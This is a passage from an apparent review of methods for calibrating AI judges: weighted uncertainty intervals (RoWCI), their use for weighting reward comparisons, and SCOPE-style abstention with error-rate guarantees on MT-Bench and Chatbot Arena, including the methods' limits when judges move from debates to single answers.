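Using a few features avoids a problem Afrin and Shihab had when they based weights on the words of the questions. Their classifier usually separated the two tasks perfectly, so no old example resembled the new ones enough to get extra weight, and the weighting changed almost nothing. RoWCI produced intervals closer to the intended coverage than other methods did when the model, the topic or the way responses were produced changed.

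The method's main assumption is that answers with the same features are right equally often in the old and new material. This may not hold when the judge moves from debates to single answers. The absence of a serious objection in a debate suggests that an answer is right, but in an assistant's paragraph it may only mean that nobody looked for one. The method also requires two labelled sets, fresh unlabelled answers and extra work by the judge to extract the features.

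The intervals may be most useful when the judge's scores serve as a reward. Lee and colleagues compare several responses to the same prompt and give less weight to comparisons that involve a wide interval. They re-estimate the weights at every training step because the policy's responses keep changing. In relative terms, average accuracy was 5.2 percent higher than with the best competing method on familiar kinds of problems and 7.0 percent higher on unfamiliar ones. The judge stayed fixed, so these gains came from using its scores more carefully.

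### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) introduces a method for judges that choose between two responses. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities for each response. If the judge gives a response a 90 percent chance of being better when it comes first but 30 percent when it comes second, the average is 60 percent, which counts as unsure.

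The developer then uses labelled pairs to set a cut-off for how sure the judge must be. For a target error rate of 10 percent, each correct verdict above the cut-off subtracts 0.1 from a running total and each wrong one adds 0.9. The total must end at −1 or lower. With 100 verdicts above the cut-off, nine mistakes give −1, which passes. Ten give 0, so the developer has to try a different cut-off.

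On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot responses with human preferences, the four judges were wrong on 22 to 27 percent of pairs when they had to answer every time. With abstention, their error rates fell to just below 10 percent, but they answered only 25 to 54 percent of the pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a similar collection, they answered 43 to 58 percent. The main drawback of abstaining is that people or a stronger model would have to judge the remaining pairs. The method also requires two readings of every pair and access to the judge's probabilities.

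The guarantee holds only if the labelled pairs resemble the new ones, so it might not hold for an assistant's answers if the cut-off was chosen on debates. A single paragraph also can't be shown in two orders, as a pair can, and Badshah and colleagues leave single responses to future work. Other methods give a set of possible verdicts instead of a probability. *CS-WCP* (2026) advises treating a large set as an abstention, so a judge that can rule out neither "right" nor "wrong" should pass the answer to a person.

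Letting a judge abstain can make transfer look better than it is. A debate-trained judge that answers only the easiest tenth of ordinary questions may have a very low error rate and still be almost no help to the office manager. If judges are allowed to abstain, experimenters should compare their error rates when they answer the same share of questions.
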